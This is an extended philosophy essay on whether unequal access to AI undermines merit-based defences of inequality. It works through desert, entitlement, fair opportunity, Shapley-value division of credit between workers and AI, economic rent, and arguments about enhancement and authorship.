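# Does Unequal Access to AI Undermine Merit-Based Defences of Inequality?

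## Merit, desert and AI as a source of capability

People who defend inequality on the basis of merit hold that some may justly have more income or better positions than others because they earned them through talent, effort or contribution. In their view, an unequal result is just if everyone had a fair opportunity to compete and rewards went to people according to their merit. Artificial intelligence complicates both conditions, because what a worker can produce now depends partly on AI systems that only some people can get.

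The usual illustration is a footrace. Lyndon Johnson may have been the first to use it, in a speech at Howard University in June 1965, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023). The medal has to go to whoever crosses the line first, not to the runner with the lightest skin, but the winner deserves it only if the runners also started level. In a society, the medals are jobs and pay, and a level start means things like good schools for poor children and taxes on inheritance.

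Because an economy divides income by degrees, a merit-based defence of inequality also needs a rule for how much more the better performers should get. Aristotle held that shares should be proportional to merit. Under this rule, if three people share 100 units of some good and the third has twice the merit of each of the others, the just split is 25, 25 and 50. Equal shares would be just only if all three had equal merit. Few contemporary philosophers accept desert as the whole of justice, but Thomas Mulligan, who does, cites a good deal of experimental work in which people of different classes, cultures and political views find merit-based distribution fair.

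The word "meritocracy" had appeared in print by 1956, but Michael Young made it famous with *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire whose invented Tory narrator defines merit as intelligence plus effort (Ashenden, 2026, *What Michael Young actually said*). In *Down with meritocracy* (2001), Young complained that politicians had adopted his warning as a slogan. He thought it made sense to appoint people to jobs on merit, but feared that those judged to have merit would harden into a new class with no room for anyone else.

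### Merit, desert and entitlement

A person's merit consists of the qualities or performance relevant to a position or reward, such as skill at the job, so it depends on context. Einstein had great merit as a physicist but, as far as we know, none as a baseball player. A bricklayer's merits are strength, reliability and precise work.

We usually judge merit by what people produce, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meritocracy gives two cases in which output and merit differ. Jones wins a Nobel Prize in physics for research that he stole, so the prize overstates his merit as a physicist. Daryl has more merit than John, being faster, more careful and more skilled, but both have applied to a widget factory full of racists whose hostility would push Daryl's output below John's. Someone who counts performance itself as merit, as people often do when discussing pay, will see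 less of a gap between the two. But the gap is harder to ignore when an AI system produces part of the output.

To deserve a good is to be worthy of it because of something about oneself or something one did, regardless of the rules. The fact that makes someone deserving is called the desert basis. If a student deserves a high grade because her coursework was excellent, the basis is the excellence of the work. People often agree that someone deserves something but disagree about the basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of an employee who works hard, produces a lot, stays loyal to the firm and has sick relatives to support. Most of us would give him a raise, but not necessarily for the same reason. One fairly uncontroversial restriction is that the basis must be a fact about the person who deserves, so nobody deserves prison for a crime that someone else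 committed. Much of the argument about AI is over whether work done with a machine's help is a fact about the worker in the way desert requires.

Merit is often proposed as a basis for desert, though philosophers disagree about how the two relate. Jeppe von Platz uses "desert" for a person's character and "merit" for the achievements that result from it, while John Lucas uses the words the other way round.

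Entitlement is a claim to a good under the rules in force or through free exchange, whether or not the person deserves it. A customer whose toaster breaks under guarantee is entitled to a refund. If a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to the poor one who looked after him, the vicious grandchild is legally entitled to money he does not deserve. A person can also deserve something without being entitled to it. An athlete who has trained for years deserves the chance to compete, but no rule entitles her to it if the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute.

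The footrace can also separate entitlement from desert. If the rules give every blonde runner a ten-second head start and a blonde narrowly beats a brunette, the blonde is entitled to the medal, but the brunette deserves it because she ran faster. Someone who thinks justice is about desert will want to change the rules. A libertarian will say that the blonde should keep her medal if all the runners joined freely and nobody misled them, since there is no deeper standard by which to fault the race. So if the defence of inequality is based on entitlement, a person who wins with AI might have a good claim to the winnings without deserving them.

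### Formal and fair opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity exists when positions are open to all and go to the best qualified, though some philosophers use "formal" only for the first requirement and call the second "meritocratic". In 1962 Bernard Williams imagined a society that meets both requirements without giving the poor a real chance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* retells the case. The society has a prestigious warrior class that once recruited only from wealthy families. After a reform, anyone may compete and the selectors choose the physically strongest, but the wealthy still win every place because the poor are too underfed to compete.

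Fair equality of opportunity, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, requires that people with the same talent and motivation have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. The encyclopedia entry extends the warrior story to show what this might involve. Suppose everyone now has enough food, and the poorer schools teach the same agility and sword classes as the richer ones. Wealthy families then hire private sword tutors, whom poor families cannot afford, and the wealthy children pull ahead again. The contest is open and the best fighters win, but of two children with the same talent and motivation, the one with a tutor has the better chance.

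An expensive AI subscription looks a lot like the sword tutor. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) makes the general point that people who can neither afford such systems nor get them through a school or employer might be at an unfair disadvantage.

Neither kind of equal opportunity determines what rewards successful applicants should receive. A society could give every post to the best-qualified applicant and pay all posts the same. A defence of unequal pay also needs a claim about reward, such as that people who contribute more deserve more.

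### Tools and enhancements

The comparison with the tutor fails in one respect, because sword lessons make the child a better fighter, while an AI system may do the work without making its user better at anything.

Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for improvements in decision-making and mental performance generally. Similarly, AI augmentation is using AI to perform mental work better than one could unaided, whether or not one's own abilities change. Within that category they distinguish enhancements, which alter how a person functions, either by raising some capacity beyond the normal or by adding one that normal people lack. A calculator is a tool, not an enhancement, because it gives us the right product without making us better at multiplication.

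A rough test of whether AI has improved someone's own ability is to take the technology away and see what she can still do. An accountant who has practised with an AI tutor may still spot errors without it, but if the AI was spotting them for her, she will be no better at it than before. A tutor that brings a weak accountant up to ordinary competence is not an enhancement in Erler and Müller's sense, since it does not take her beyond the normal. For judging merit, though, it is probably more useful to ask whether her own ability changed.

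Erler and Müller discuss a philosophical challenge to the distinction between a worker's own reasoning and that of a tool. On the extended mind thesis, an external object can become part of a person's mind. Andy Clark, one of the thesis's original proponents, gives three conditions: the person can rely on having the object and typically uses it, accepts what it supplies more or less automatically, and can get at the information easily when needed. A worker who keeps an AI system open all day and accepts all its answers without checking comes close to meeting them. If the thesis is right and the conditions are met, the AI's reasoning is the worker's own, and the AI is more than a tool. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial. It also gives an odd result as a guide to merit. Because the second condition requires near-automatic acceptance, a worker who checks the AI's answers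 before using them would have a weaker claim to the reasoning than one who pastes them in unread.

By late 2026, AI systems can do far more for a worker than a calculator can. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, unveiled in July, carries out tasks across a person's applications and files, according to Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that the gains are getting harder to measure. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human testers. On its original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue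 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI performance is less consistent in office work, and it depends heavily on the model. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) put 18 leading models through simulated nine-hour workdays in 56 invented companies, each with 15 simulated colleagues, and counted a day as solved only if the model met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 stayed below 20%. The models worked alone, so these scores are only a loose guide to how much a person gains by working with one. Human judgment also still matters. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

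### Four workers

In an invented example, Ruth, Paul, Rick and Pam do the same job and work equally hard. Ruth and Paul have a natural advantage because they were born with more talent for the job than Rick and Pam. Ruth and Rick have a social advantage because they come from richer families than Paul and Pam. The table gives each worker's output, in units of equal quality, under three arrangements.

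| Worker | Talent | Family | Nobody has AI | All have the best AI | Only the richer two have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | more | richer | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Paul | more | poorer | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Rick | less | richer | 60 | 115 | 115 |
| Pam | less | poorer | 60 | 115 | 60 |

Suppose also that the AI is purely a tool, so anyone who loses access drops back to 100 or 60. The numbers are hypothetical, but the assumption that the less talented gain more from the same system (55 units against 30) needs evidence. With these numbers, universal access shrinks the gap between the talented and the less talented from 40 units to 15.

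When only the richer two have the AI, Rick outproduces Paul by 15 units. He leads only because Paul lacks the AI, since Paul would outproduce him if both or neither had it. Ruth and Paul have equal talent and make equal effort, so her 30-unit lead over him comes entirely from the AI that her family's money bought.

Paul still makes 100 units, but he does worse in any contest where rank or relative output counts. If the four split a fixed pay pool in proportion to output, as Aristotle's rule suggests, Paul gets about 31% of it when nobody has AI and 25% when only Ruth and Rick do. Pam's share falls from 19% to 15%, while Rick's rises from 19% to 28%. But buyers get the full benefit of Rick's 115 units, and an employer with one promotion to give, choosing between Rick and Paul on what each will produce next year, has a clear reason to pick Rick.

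Does Rick merit his place above Paul, and can Ruth defend her lead by pointing to what she produces? The answers depend on several further questions. The first is which defence of inequality is at issue, because until we know that, we can't tell whether unequal access defeats it.

1. What is the claim on Rick's behalf? He might appeal to effort, talent, contribution or free exchange, and these need not give the same verdict.
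2. Does help from AI weaken that claim? If it does, is the capability Rick bought any worse a ground for reward than the talent Paul was born with?
3. How closely do real workplaces resemble the example? That turns on who can use the best systems, who gains most when everyone has the same one, and whether exams, hiring and pay still pick out merit.
4. Is the inequality unjust on egalitarian grounds? Luck egalitarians object when it comes from unchosen circumstances and not from responsible choice. Relational egalitarians ask whether the four can still stand as equals, without domination or ranked status.
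5. If the defence fails, what change in access, pay or selection would restore it?

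## Which merit-based defence is being made

Someone who says that Rick earned his lead over Paul could mean that he contributed more, that he worked for it, or that he is the best person for the post. They might also mean that everyone benefits when people like Rick get more, or only that he got his money without wronging anybody. These claims depend on different facts, so AI can undermine one without affecting another. Contribution is the hardest to assess, because Rick and the AI produce his output jointly and the credit can be divided in more than one way.

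### Reward by contribution

David Miller, in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), holds that people deserve economic rewards for what they add to others' welfare by supplying things they want. Effort and talent matter because they help determine how much a person achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller thinks desert governs only one of three kinds of human relationship, and that equality and need govern the other two.

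Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, sets no such limit, but he requires that the contribution come from the person's merit. He compares a brilliant, tireless chief executive whose company fails through bad luck with a stupid, careless one whose company thrives by chance. If only contribution mattered, the careless one would deserve the higher salary, which Mulligan thinks is plainly wrong.

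This condition matters for AI because a worker can raise his output by passing on answers he doesn't understand. Mulligan says that a person who contributes for reasons unconnected to her merit doesn't deserve the extra income, but that it may be fine for her to keep it if it doesn't come at the expense of somebody deserving. If Rick's extra output only meant more goods for buyers and more money for Rick, Mulligan could accept him keeping it. With a fixed pay pool, however, some of Rick's gain comes out of Paul's share.

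Economists usually measure contribution by marginal product. A worker's marginal product is how much more the firm produces with her than it would without her, if nobody replaced her and the firm rearranged everything else as efficiently as it could. If a bakery bakes 500 loaves a day with one baker and 440 without her, her marginal product is 60 loaves a day. The market value of a worker's marginal product is her marginal revenue product.

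In a perfectly competitive market, a worker's wage equals their marginal product. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) points out that this leaves open whether paying workers their marginal product is just. The usual argument that it is just is that an economy exists to benefit its members, and that marginal revenue product measures how much a worker benefits the others. It is a rough measure at best, because it gives more weight to the wants of people with more money to spend.

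A higher marginal product also does not necessarily mean a better worker. Murray Rothbard, a strong defender of free markets, says in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that workers' value to consumers has risen mainly because capitalists supplied them with more and better equipment, not because the workers improved.

### Dividing the credit with the AI

Rick makes 60 units alone. Suppose the AI makes nothing without an operator, and together they make 115. Without Rick, output falls from 115 to zero, so his marginal product is 115. Without the AI, output falls to 60, so its marginal product is 55. Each figure correctly measures what would be lost if that party left, but they can't both be shares of the total, because they add up to 170 and there are only 115 units to divide.

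Mulligan's simplest repair is to scale the marginal products down in proportion until they fit. Rick then gets 77.8 units and the AI 37.2.

His other suggestion is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. We imagine the parties joining one at a time, note how much each adds, and average over all possible orders. Rick and the AI can join in two orders. If Rick comes first, he adds 60 and the AI then adds 55. If the AI comes first, it adds nothing and Rick then adds 115. Rick's average is (60 + 115) / 2 = 87.5 and the AI's is (55 + 0) / 2 = 27.5, which add up to 115.

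Mulligan's example has a capitalist with tools and two identical workers. The workers can produce nothing without the tools, and the tools produce nothing without a worker. With the tools, one worker makes $10 worth of goods and a second adds $7. Averaged over the six possible orders in which the three could join, the capitalist adds $9 and each worker adds $4.

Now suppose the AI improves and could make 90 units alone, while Rick still makes 60 alone and the pair still make 115. They are working through the same orders, so the 60 and the 90 overlap and can't be added together. If Rick joins first, he adds 60 and the AI adds 55, as before. If the AI joins first, it adds 90 and Rick adds only 25. His average drops to 42.5 and the AI's rises to 72.5.

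| Way of measuring the shares | AI makes 0 alone: Rick / AI | AI makes 90 alone: Rick / AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal product | 115 / 55 (sum 170) | 25 / 55 (sum 80) |
| Marginal product, scaled to 115 | 77.8 / 37.2 | 35.9 / 79.1 |
| Shapley value | 87.5 / 27.5 | 42.5 / 72.5 |

Rick's work is the same in both columns, but his Shapley share halves because the AI has become better at doing the job without him. To defend his pay as a reward for his contribution, we therefore need to know what the AI can do alone. Tests like ORGWorld measure this sort of ability, which changes with every new model.

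The Shapley value is only an illustration here, and choosing it is already a moral decision. If the AI could make all 115 units alone, Rick's marginal product would be zero, but his Shapley share would still be 30. People who think we should be paid for what would be missing without us will prefer zero, while those who think an ability deserves some credit even after a machine has made it redundant will prefer 30. Mulligan calls the axioms behind the Shapley value uncontroversial. Apart from a technical one, they require that the shares use up the whole output, that identical contributors get identical shares, and that those who add nothing get nothing. I don't think they are so uncontroversial once one of the contributors is a machine, since they treat Rick and the AI as the same kind of contributor from the start.

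Nobody pays wages to an AI, so its 27.5 units go to whoever owns or rents it. Mulligan accepts that people can deserve income from equipment, but only if they bought it with income they deserved, in a society with equal opportunity. On this view, the heir to a factory doesn't deserve the income from it, and Rick doesn't deserve his AI's share, because his family paid for the AI. On the Shapley division, he can therefore claim at most 87.5 units, less than Paul's 100.

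The same calculation helps Paul less when we compare him with Ruth. She makes 100 units alone and 130 with the AI, so her Shapley share is 115. Paul has the same talent and makes the same effort but has no AI, so his share is 100. Even after the AI's share is taken out of her output, Ruth is 15 units ahead purely because she had an AI to work with, and only equal access would close that gap.

A further problem is that a worker's marginal product can depend on other people's work. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, Behrle imagines a hundred people who build a magic house of mud and thatch. Each contributes a little, and the house would stand without any one person's share. The house multiplies whatever they put inside by a hundred. Ninety-nine of them bring one bushel of wheat each, and the last brings ten. If people deserve their marginal product, the last worker deserves the value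 of 1,000 bushels and the others 100 each. But nearly all of her 1,000 comes from a house that everyone helped to build, and nobody gets anything for building it, because no single builder made a difference.

Behrle thinks complex economies work like this house, so anyone's marginal product depends mostly on other people. *You Didn't Earn That* gives the example of lithium miners. Without lithium there would be no batteries, and an Apple product manager's work would be worth nothing, but employers pay each miner individually and would hardly miss any one of them. Behrle is writing about unequal pay in general, not AI, but the example also fits language models well. Developers train them on the writing of a huge number of people, and leaving out any one person's writing would make no noticeable difference.

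A defender of contribution could reply that we should divide the joint gains in proportion to whatever small differences people do make. Behrle answers with a variation on the house example, in which one builder accounts for 0.1% of the house's effect and each of the others for 0.001%. The first builder would collect about half of the gains for that 0.1%. Behrle also doubts that the Shapley value makes sense for specialised work. Calculating it for an investment bank analyst requires asking what the analyst would add as the first person in the economy, where no such job could exist. Rick's 60 units make sense only because people did his job before AI.

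Jeppe von Platz argues in *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split* (2021) that defenders of capitalism have no measure of contribution that is both a plausible standard of merit and a match for how an idealised market divides income between capital and labour. AI makes this problem more pressing because it moves work from labour to capital.

### When income from AI access is rent

Economic rent is income that comes from controlling something scarce rather than from one's own contribution. The classic example is income from unimproved land, where the trees grow whether or not anyone pays the landlord. Mulligan (2018), in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, uses the broader definition from modern economics, in which rent is any payment above what it takes to bring a resource, including someone's labour, into use. If a woman values an hour of leisure at €100 and a company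 pays her €121 to work that hour, €21 of that is rent. But if another company would pay her €120, that is what she gives up by taking the first job, so the rent is only €1.

If the landlord builds roads so that loggers can reach the trees, the income that repays him for the roads is a return on investment rather than rent, because he wouldn't have built them without it. The same is true of the income that repays Rick for his AI subscription and the time he spent learning to use it.

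To see how much of Rick's income is rent, suppose that buyers spend a fixed €320 on the four workers' output, and each worker is paid in proportion to how much they produce. Rick earns €60 if nobody has AI, about €91 if only he and Ruth have it, and about €75 if all four do. He produces the same 115 units in the last two cases, so roughly €16 of his €91 depends on Paul and Pam not having AI. If the subscription and the learning cost him €10, and he was willing to work for €60 before, he now needs €70 to do the work, and the other €21 is rent. Universal access would reduce that rent to €5.

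Mulligan argues that nobody can deserve rent, because desert has to rest on facts about the person who deserves, and rent depends on facts about other people, such as the absence of competitors. His example is Katy Perry. Many singers are only slightly less talented than she is but earn almost nothing. Mulligan doesn't object to her earning more in proportion to her greater talent, but he thinks the rest of the difference comes from market power.

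If several firms want workers who have AI, a rival might also offer Rick €91. Compared with that offer, his current job would seem to give him no rent at all, so it is better to compare his pay with the least he would accept to do this kind of work anywhere. Rick also may not keep the rent. An AI company that knew what its product was worth to him could raise the price until he was hardly better off than before, and so collect the rent itself.

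### Reward by effort

Rewarding effort appeals to people who think we should get credit only for what we control, since we control how hard we try more than we control our talents or what buyers want. But the effort still has to be useful. In Mulligan's example of a community garden, a man who tirelessly weeds an unplanted plot doesn't deserve extra vegetables. Mulligan notes that some defenders of effort, such as Wojciech Sadurski, agree.

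Our four workers try equally hard, so effort can't justify any of the gaps between them, with or without AI. Real employers rarely see effort directly and tend to infer it from results. So the effort-based defence works only if people who produce more have generally tried harder, and it fails where AI lets some people produce more without trying harder.

Mulligan's main objection is that people often work hard now to make later work easier. If pay followed present effort alone, someone who had spent a year learning to direct AI agents would earn less than a colleague who still did everything by hand. Mulligan allows that an effort theorist may be able to count past effort too, which here would include the year of learning. How much credit a person should get for effort when AI does part of the task is a separate question.

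Mulligan also cites a Swedish study by Björklund, Jäntti and Roemer, which attributed 76% of income inequality to effort, 13% to IQ and 8% to parental income. But "effort" was whatever the study's other variables left unexplained, so it could include natural traits the study didn't control for. A similar study today that left out AI access could easily count some of the benefits of that access as effort.

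### Choosing the best qualified

George Sher's *Desert* (1987) defends hiring on merit in a way that doesn't depend on what the job pays. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an employer who looks only at how well applicants can do the work treats them all, including those she rejects, as agents whose deliberate actions can make a difference. Mulligan gives the example of Rose, who gave up travel, hobbies and perhaps romance to become an excellent philosopher. Her sacrifices count for nothing when she loses a job to Billy, who gets it through his connections without having to make similar ones.

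For this defence to work, selection must depend on something about the applicants themselves, and they must be able to affect the outcome through their actions. Suppose Rick and Paul both want a promotion, and Rick produced more last year. If the employer supplies the AI, Paul would make 130 units in the new post and Rick 115, so Paul is better qualified and an employer who goes by last year's output would pick the wrong man. If the winner has to bring his own AI, Rick would still make more.

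The encyclopedia entry discusses two saleswomen. One sells more because racist customers prefer her race, which is not a merit, and the other sells more because she is personable, which is. Rick's subscription involves no prejudice, but like the first saleswoman's race, it is not a skill. Nobody objects when a delivery firm asks drivers to bring their own vans, so his defenders could reply that a subscription can be a qualification too. But the firm is then hiring a van along with a driver, and respect for agency only explains why it should choose the better driver.

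AI could also defeat the defence by hiding applicants' own abilities from the employer. If she can't tell Rick's skill from the system's, she isn't responding to what he can do, even if she sincerely wants to hire the best person.

### Merit as an incentive

Some philosophers value merit only for its results. Adam Swift and Gordon Marshall (1997) accept that a society will produce most if people do the jobs they are best at, but deny that this shows anyone deserves higher pay. Norman Daniels defended a similar view of jobs in "Merit and Meritocracy" (1978). In his example, Jill is better than Jack at each of two jobs, and they both want the same one. Daniels argues that Jack should get it if total output is higher with him in that job and Jill in the other.

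The same reasoning applies to AI. With only two subscriptions for our four workers, total output would be 405 units if the richer two had them and 380 if the more talented two did. Output would be highest, at 430, if Rick and Pam had them, because AI adds 55 units each for Rick and Pam but only 30 each for Ruth and Paul. So efficiency doesn't support distributing AI by family wealth. If the supplier could serve all four, output would be 490, and the efficiency argument would favour universal access unless the extra subscriptions cost more than the added output was worth.

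Defending unequal pay requires a slightly different argument, that people would produce less without it. For this to apply to Rick, he would have to be unwilling to buy the AI or learn to use it for less than he now gets. But the €10 that covers his costs would be enough to persuade him, so the €21 of rent buys no extra work. Mulligan concludes that governments could take rents away without making the economy less efficient.

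The defender could better reply that high returns to early users encourage them to discover what AI is good for, and that their subscriptions pay for better systems. This argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction about investment, and it would justify only as much inequality as the investment required. Equal access would also weaken the case for picking the most talented, because it would narrow their lead.

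### Entitlement without desert

Robert Nozick and Friedrich Hayek both defended market inequalities without claiming that the winners deserve them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that people are entitled to what they justly acquired when no one owned it, or received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. Theft and fraud must be put right, but holdings need not match merit, need or any other pattern. In his example, a million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. If everyone owned their money justly beforehand, Nozick sees no ground for complaint afterwards.

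On this view Rick's position is strong, because his parents gave him money that was theirs, he bought a subscription, and his employer agreed to pay him. Whether his real contribution was 115 units or 42.5 doesn't matter. But his defenders can then no longer say that he deserves to be ahead. Mulligan, in *What's Wrong with Libertarianism*, argues that meritocratic and libertarian justice are incompatible, though many people assume they go together. A libertarian would let a business owner hire a less able friend, and would let a drunken executive who has bankrupted the firm collect the €50 million in his contract.

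But rejecting desert doesn't commit anyone to Nozick's conclusions. In *Desert or dignity?*, Napoletano denies that wages are the kind of thing people can deserve, but still wants to explain what makes some wages unjust.

Unequal access to AI doesn't by itself defeat an entitlement. Fraud could, for example if Rick had promised his clients to do the work by hand. So could an earlier injustice, for example if the developer trained its system on material it had no right to use. Nozick also holds that nobody may make others worse off by taking over something they need. A man may not seize the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. But a medical researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it cheaply hasn't taken away anything people had before. An AI company looks more like the researcher, unless it has bought up the chips or electricity its rivals need.

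Hayek's argument in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) is more about consequences. By "merit" he means something like praiseworthy effort and sacrifice, which is narrower than the skills and performance that employers look for. He thinks pay should follow the value of the result to others, because we want people to achieve "a maximum of usefulness at a minimum of pain and sacrifice". If AI lets Rick produce nearly twice as much with no extra trouble, Hayek would see that as a success.

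He also feared that an authority with the power to reward people by merit would be tyrannical. David Schmidtz and Peter Boettke reply that this is an objection to central planning, not to merit, and that markets may well recognise merit better than planners do.

Hayek's defence depends more than Nozick's on how AI spreads, because Hayek appeals to the benefits of free markets. He argued that when the rich buy new things that are still luxuries, they pay for the experiments that later make those things cheap enough for everyone else. This argument could justify Rick's head start only if the best AI reaches Paul and Pam while they still have careers to use it in.

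## Does help from AI make success less deserved

Suppose that Ruth, Paul, Rick and Pam have equal access to the same AI. Each has to find out why a client's costs rose last year and write a report about it, but they put in different amounts of effort. Ruth does all the work without the AI. Paul tells the AI what to look for, section by section, and checks what it produces. Rick types a single prompt and forwards the answer unread. Pam has an AI agent work through the client's records for three days, then skims the result. The client gets four equally good reports, and inborn talent makes no difference to this task. Many of us would still give Ruth the most credit and Rick the least.

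### Douglas's desert thesis

Philosophers debated this question about drugs before they debated it about AI. In *Enhancement and desert*, Douglas (2018) imagines two young scientists, Acheson and Baird, who get the top two scores in the entrance exam for a doctoral programme. Acheson scored so well only because she took a drug that helped her concentrate, while Baird prepared exceptionally well. Most people would say Baird deserves her place more.

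Douglas describes a generalisation from such cases, which he calls the desert thesis. It holds that people who succeed with enhancements always, or almost always, deserve the resulting goods less than similar people who achieve the same thing without them. He uses "enhancements" to mean biomedical interventions, such as drugs, that raise a healthy person's capacities. To make the comparison fair, he assumes that both people started with the same ability and that the unenhanced one made up the difference through effort or training. He is asking what people deserve, not what they are entitled to.

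Douglas rejects the thesis because he thinks the best arguments for it either fail or cover only special cases. One argument is that enhancement is wrong in itself, and that people deserve success less when they achieve it by doing wrong. A figure skater who wins gold because he injured a rival deserves it less than the usual champion. Douglas accepts this principle but points out that it applies only if we have already shown the enhancement to be wrong, so the appeal to desert adds little to the case against enhancement. The same is true of AI. If Rick had promised the client to do the work himself, he would deserve his fee less, but only because he broke a promise.

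### Effort nobody needed to make

A more natural complaint about Rick is that he hardly did anything. In another of Douglas's cases, Irvine and Jardine are equally good runners who have trained equally hard, and both finish a marathon in just under three hours, faster than either has run before. Irvine did it by pushing herself exceptionally hard on the day, and Jardine did it by taking a supplement that the rules allow. Irvine seems to deserve her success more, because she tried harder.

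Douglas replies that harder work earns extra credit only if there was some reason to do it. If two people can each get the same result in an easy way or a hard way, and there is no reason to choose the hard way, the extra effort is gratuitous. It would be odd if making things difficult for ourselves made us more deserving. He tests this on two scientists, Kerr and Lester, who make the same discovery with the same statistical software. Lester's copy worked, but Kerr wanted a challenge and had a colleague put bugs in hers. Douglas doesn't feel that Kerr deserves more praise, but he can explain why some people may. Her persistence is evidence that she would have made the effort if it had been necessary, and we may be admiring that readiness.

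So Ruth gets no extra credit for writing her report without AI unless she had a reason to. Douglas allows that effort is part of the point of some activities, and suspects that this is true of many sports. It is rarely true of office work, but there can be other reasons to do that work unaided. Someone who never analyses accounts herself may lose the ability to tell when an AI has got them wrong, and trainees need to do some of the work to learn it. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of scientific publishing, warns that junior researchers may lose much of their on-the-job training as senior ones give the writing and analysis to language models instead.

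Douglas's reply also applies to AI, but it proves less there. It shows that Ruth doesn't deserve more than Rick for working harder than she needed to, but not that Rick deserves anything. Jardine took a supplement but still had to run 26 miles, whereas Rick wrote one sentence. If one sentence is enough to get a good report, perhaps Ruth and Rick are equally deserving because neither deserves much for it. That is hard on Ruth, who did exactly what would have earned her the fee before the AI existed.

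She could answer that hers is still the greater achievement. Gordon (2024), in *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, describes Gwen Bradford's view that overcoming difficulty makes an achievement more valuable than getting the same result by luck or through someone else's help. But the client is paying for a report, and it isn't obvious why he should pay more for one that was harder to write. Leiter Reports (2026) describes philosophers who defend AI in research on similar grounds, asking who would mind how researchers had found a working cancer cure. Patients wouldn't mind, but a committee awarding a prize for the cure would have to know what the winner did. Anyone who defends unequal pay as deserved likewise has to know what the people being paid did.

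### Responsibility for what the AI did

Finally, Douglas challenges the idea that people who succeed with help aren't fully responsible for their success. Daniel Tobey compared enhancement to ordering in a meal instead of cooking it. The food may taste better, but it isn't ours. People are responsible for a success in this sense when it counts as a product of their own agency. A yachtswoman who wins a regatta in an especially fast boat lent by a friend seems less responsible for winning, and less deserving, than if she had won in an ordinary boat.

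One explanation is that responsibility is a fixed sum, so any responsibility the boat's designer bears reduces the sailor's share. Douglas replies that total responsibility can grow as more people share it. If three people rob a shop together and a fourth robs another shop alone, each of the three is more than a third as responsible as the fourth, and we wouldn't cut each one's punishment to a third of his.

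This helps Rick less than it might seem to, because pay, unlike responsibility, comes out of a fixed sum. Even if he is wholly responsible for the report, he may have contributed only part of its value, so anyone who defends his pay as a reward for contribution still has to divide the credit between him and the AI. The robbery is also a case of blame, and credit may work differently. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people who use these systems can deserve blame for bad results without deserving as much credit for good ones. If Rick's report had contained an invented figure, the client could rightly have blamed him for not checking, but he can't claim as much praise when the figures happen to be correct. Blame needn't lead to punishment, though. de Fine Licht (2026), who writes about careless AI-made work, favours reforming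 workplaces and supporting workers, and reserves sanctions for high-stakes settings and for people who repeatedly and deliberately offload their work.

The other explanation is that the sailor outsourced part of the job, so winning took less of her own agency. Douglas replies that needing less agency doesn't generally make us less responsible. A scientist who happens to work somewhere quiet and inspiring needs less agency than a colleague in worse conditions, but we don't think her discoveries are less hers. Full responsibility may require only a certain minimum of agency, or it may require a particular kind, executive control, which means deciding how to use one's own abilities, other people's help and other available resources. On the second view, a racing driver who helped choose his car's technology would be fully responsible for winning, however fast the car was.

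An AI system can work out answers itself, so the quiet room is a poor model for it. A scientist in a quiet room still has to do the science, and Acheson still had to work out every exam answer even with the drug. Douglas accepts that an enhancement undermines desert when it dramatically reduces the agency a person invests. He expects such cases to be rare, but they may be common with AI.

Gordon's examples suggest a way to spot them, which is to ask whether a beginner with the same help would have done as well. She imagines a heart surgeon whose glasses display the patient's vital signs and medical history over her view of the heart, so she easily notices the risk of a complication. Gordon argues that the success is still mainly due to the surgeon's ability, because an amateur wearing the same glasses wouldn't have drawn the same conclusion. A beginner in Paul's place would probably produce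 a worse report, whereas one who copied Rick's prompt would get the same report he did.

Gordon cites Joel Feinberg's view that we deserve credit for an outcome in proportion to how far our character or abilities caused it. By that measure, Paul deserves less credit than Ruth, because the AI partly caused his success. If executive control is enough, they could deserve equal credit.

### Directing, prompting and leaving it to an agent

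Universities have long given credit to people who direct work that others write up, which offers a precedent for Paul. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares two professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, an outline and some citations, and he drafts a paper. She criticises the draft, he revises it, and she checks the argument and references before adding her name as senior author. Jones follows the same steps with a language model, also called Charlie.

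Medical journals require an author to contribute substantially to the conception of the work or to its data, draft the work or revise it critically, approve the final version, and be accountable for it. Smith meets all four requirements without writing a word. Since Jones made the same contributions, Hurshman and colleagues conclude that she is an author if Smith is.

Hurshman and colleagues don't rule out denying that Smith is an author, but they point out that many human researchers would then lose their authorship as well. They agree that Smith did something valuable that Jones didn't when she trained a junior colleague, but this is not a contribution to the paper. Jones may even have the stronger claim in one respect, because he has to vouch for everything, since a language model can't answer for its part of the work as a postdoc can. According to Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered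 Philosophy*, this lack of accountability is one reason major publishers refuse to list AI systems as authors.

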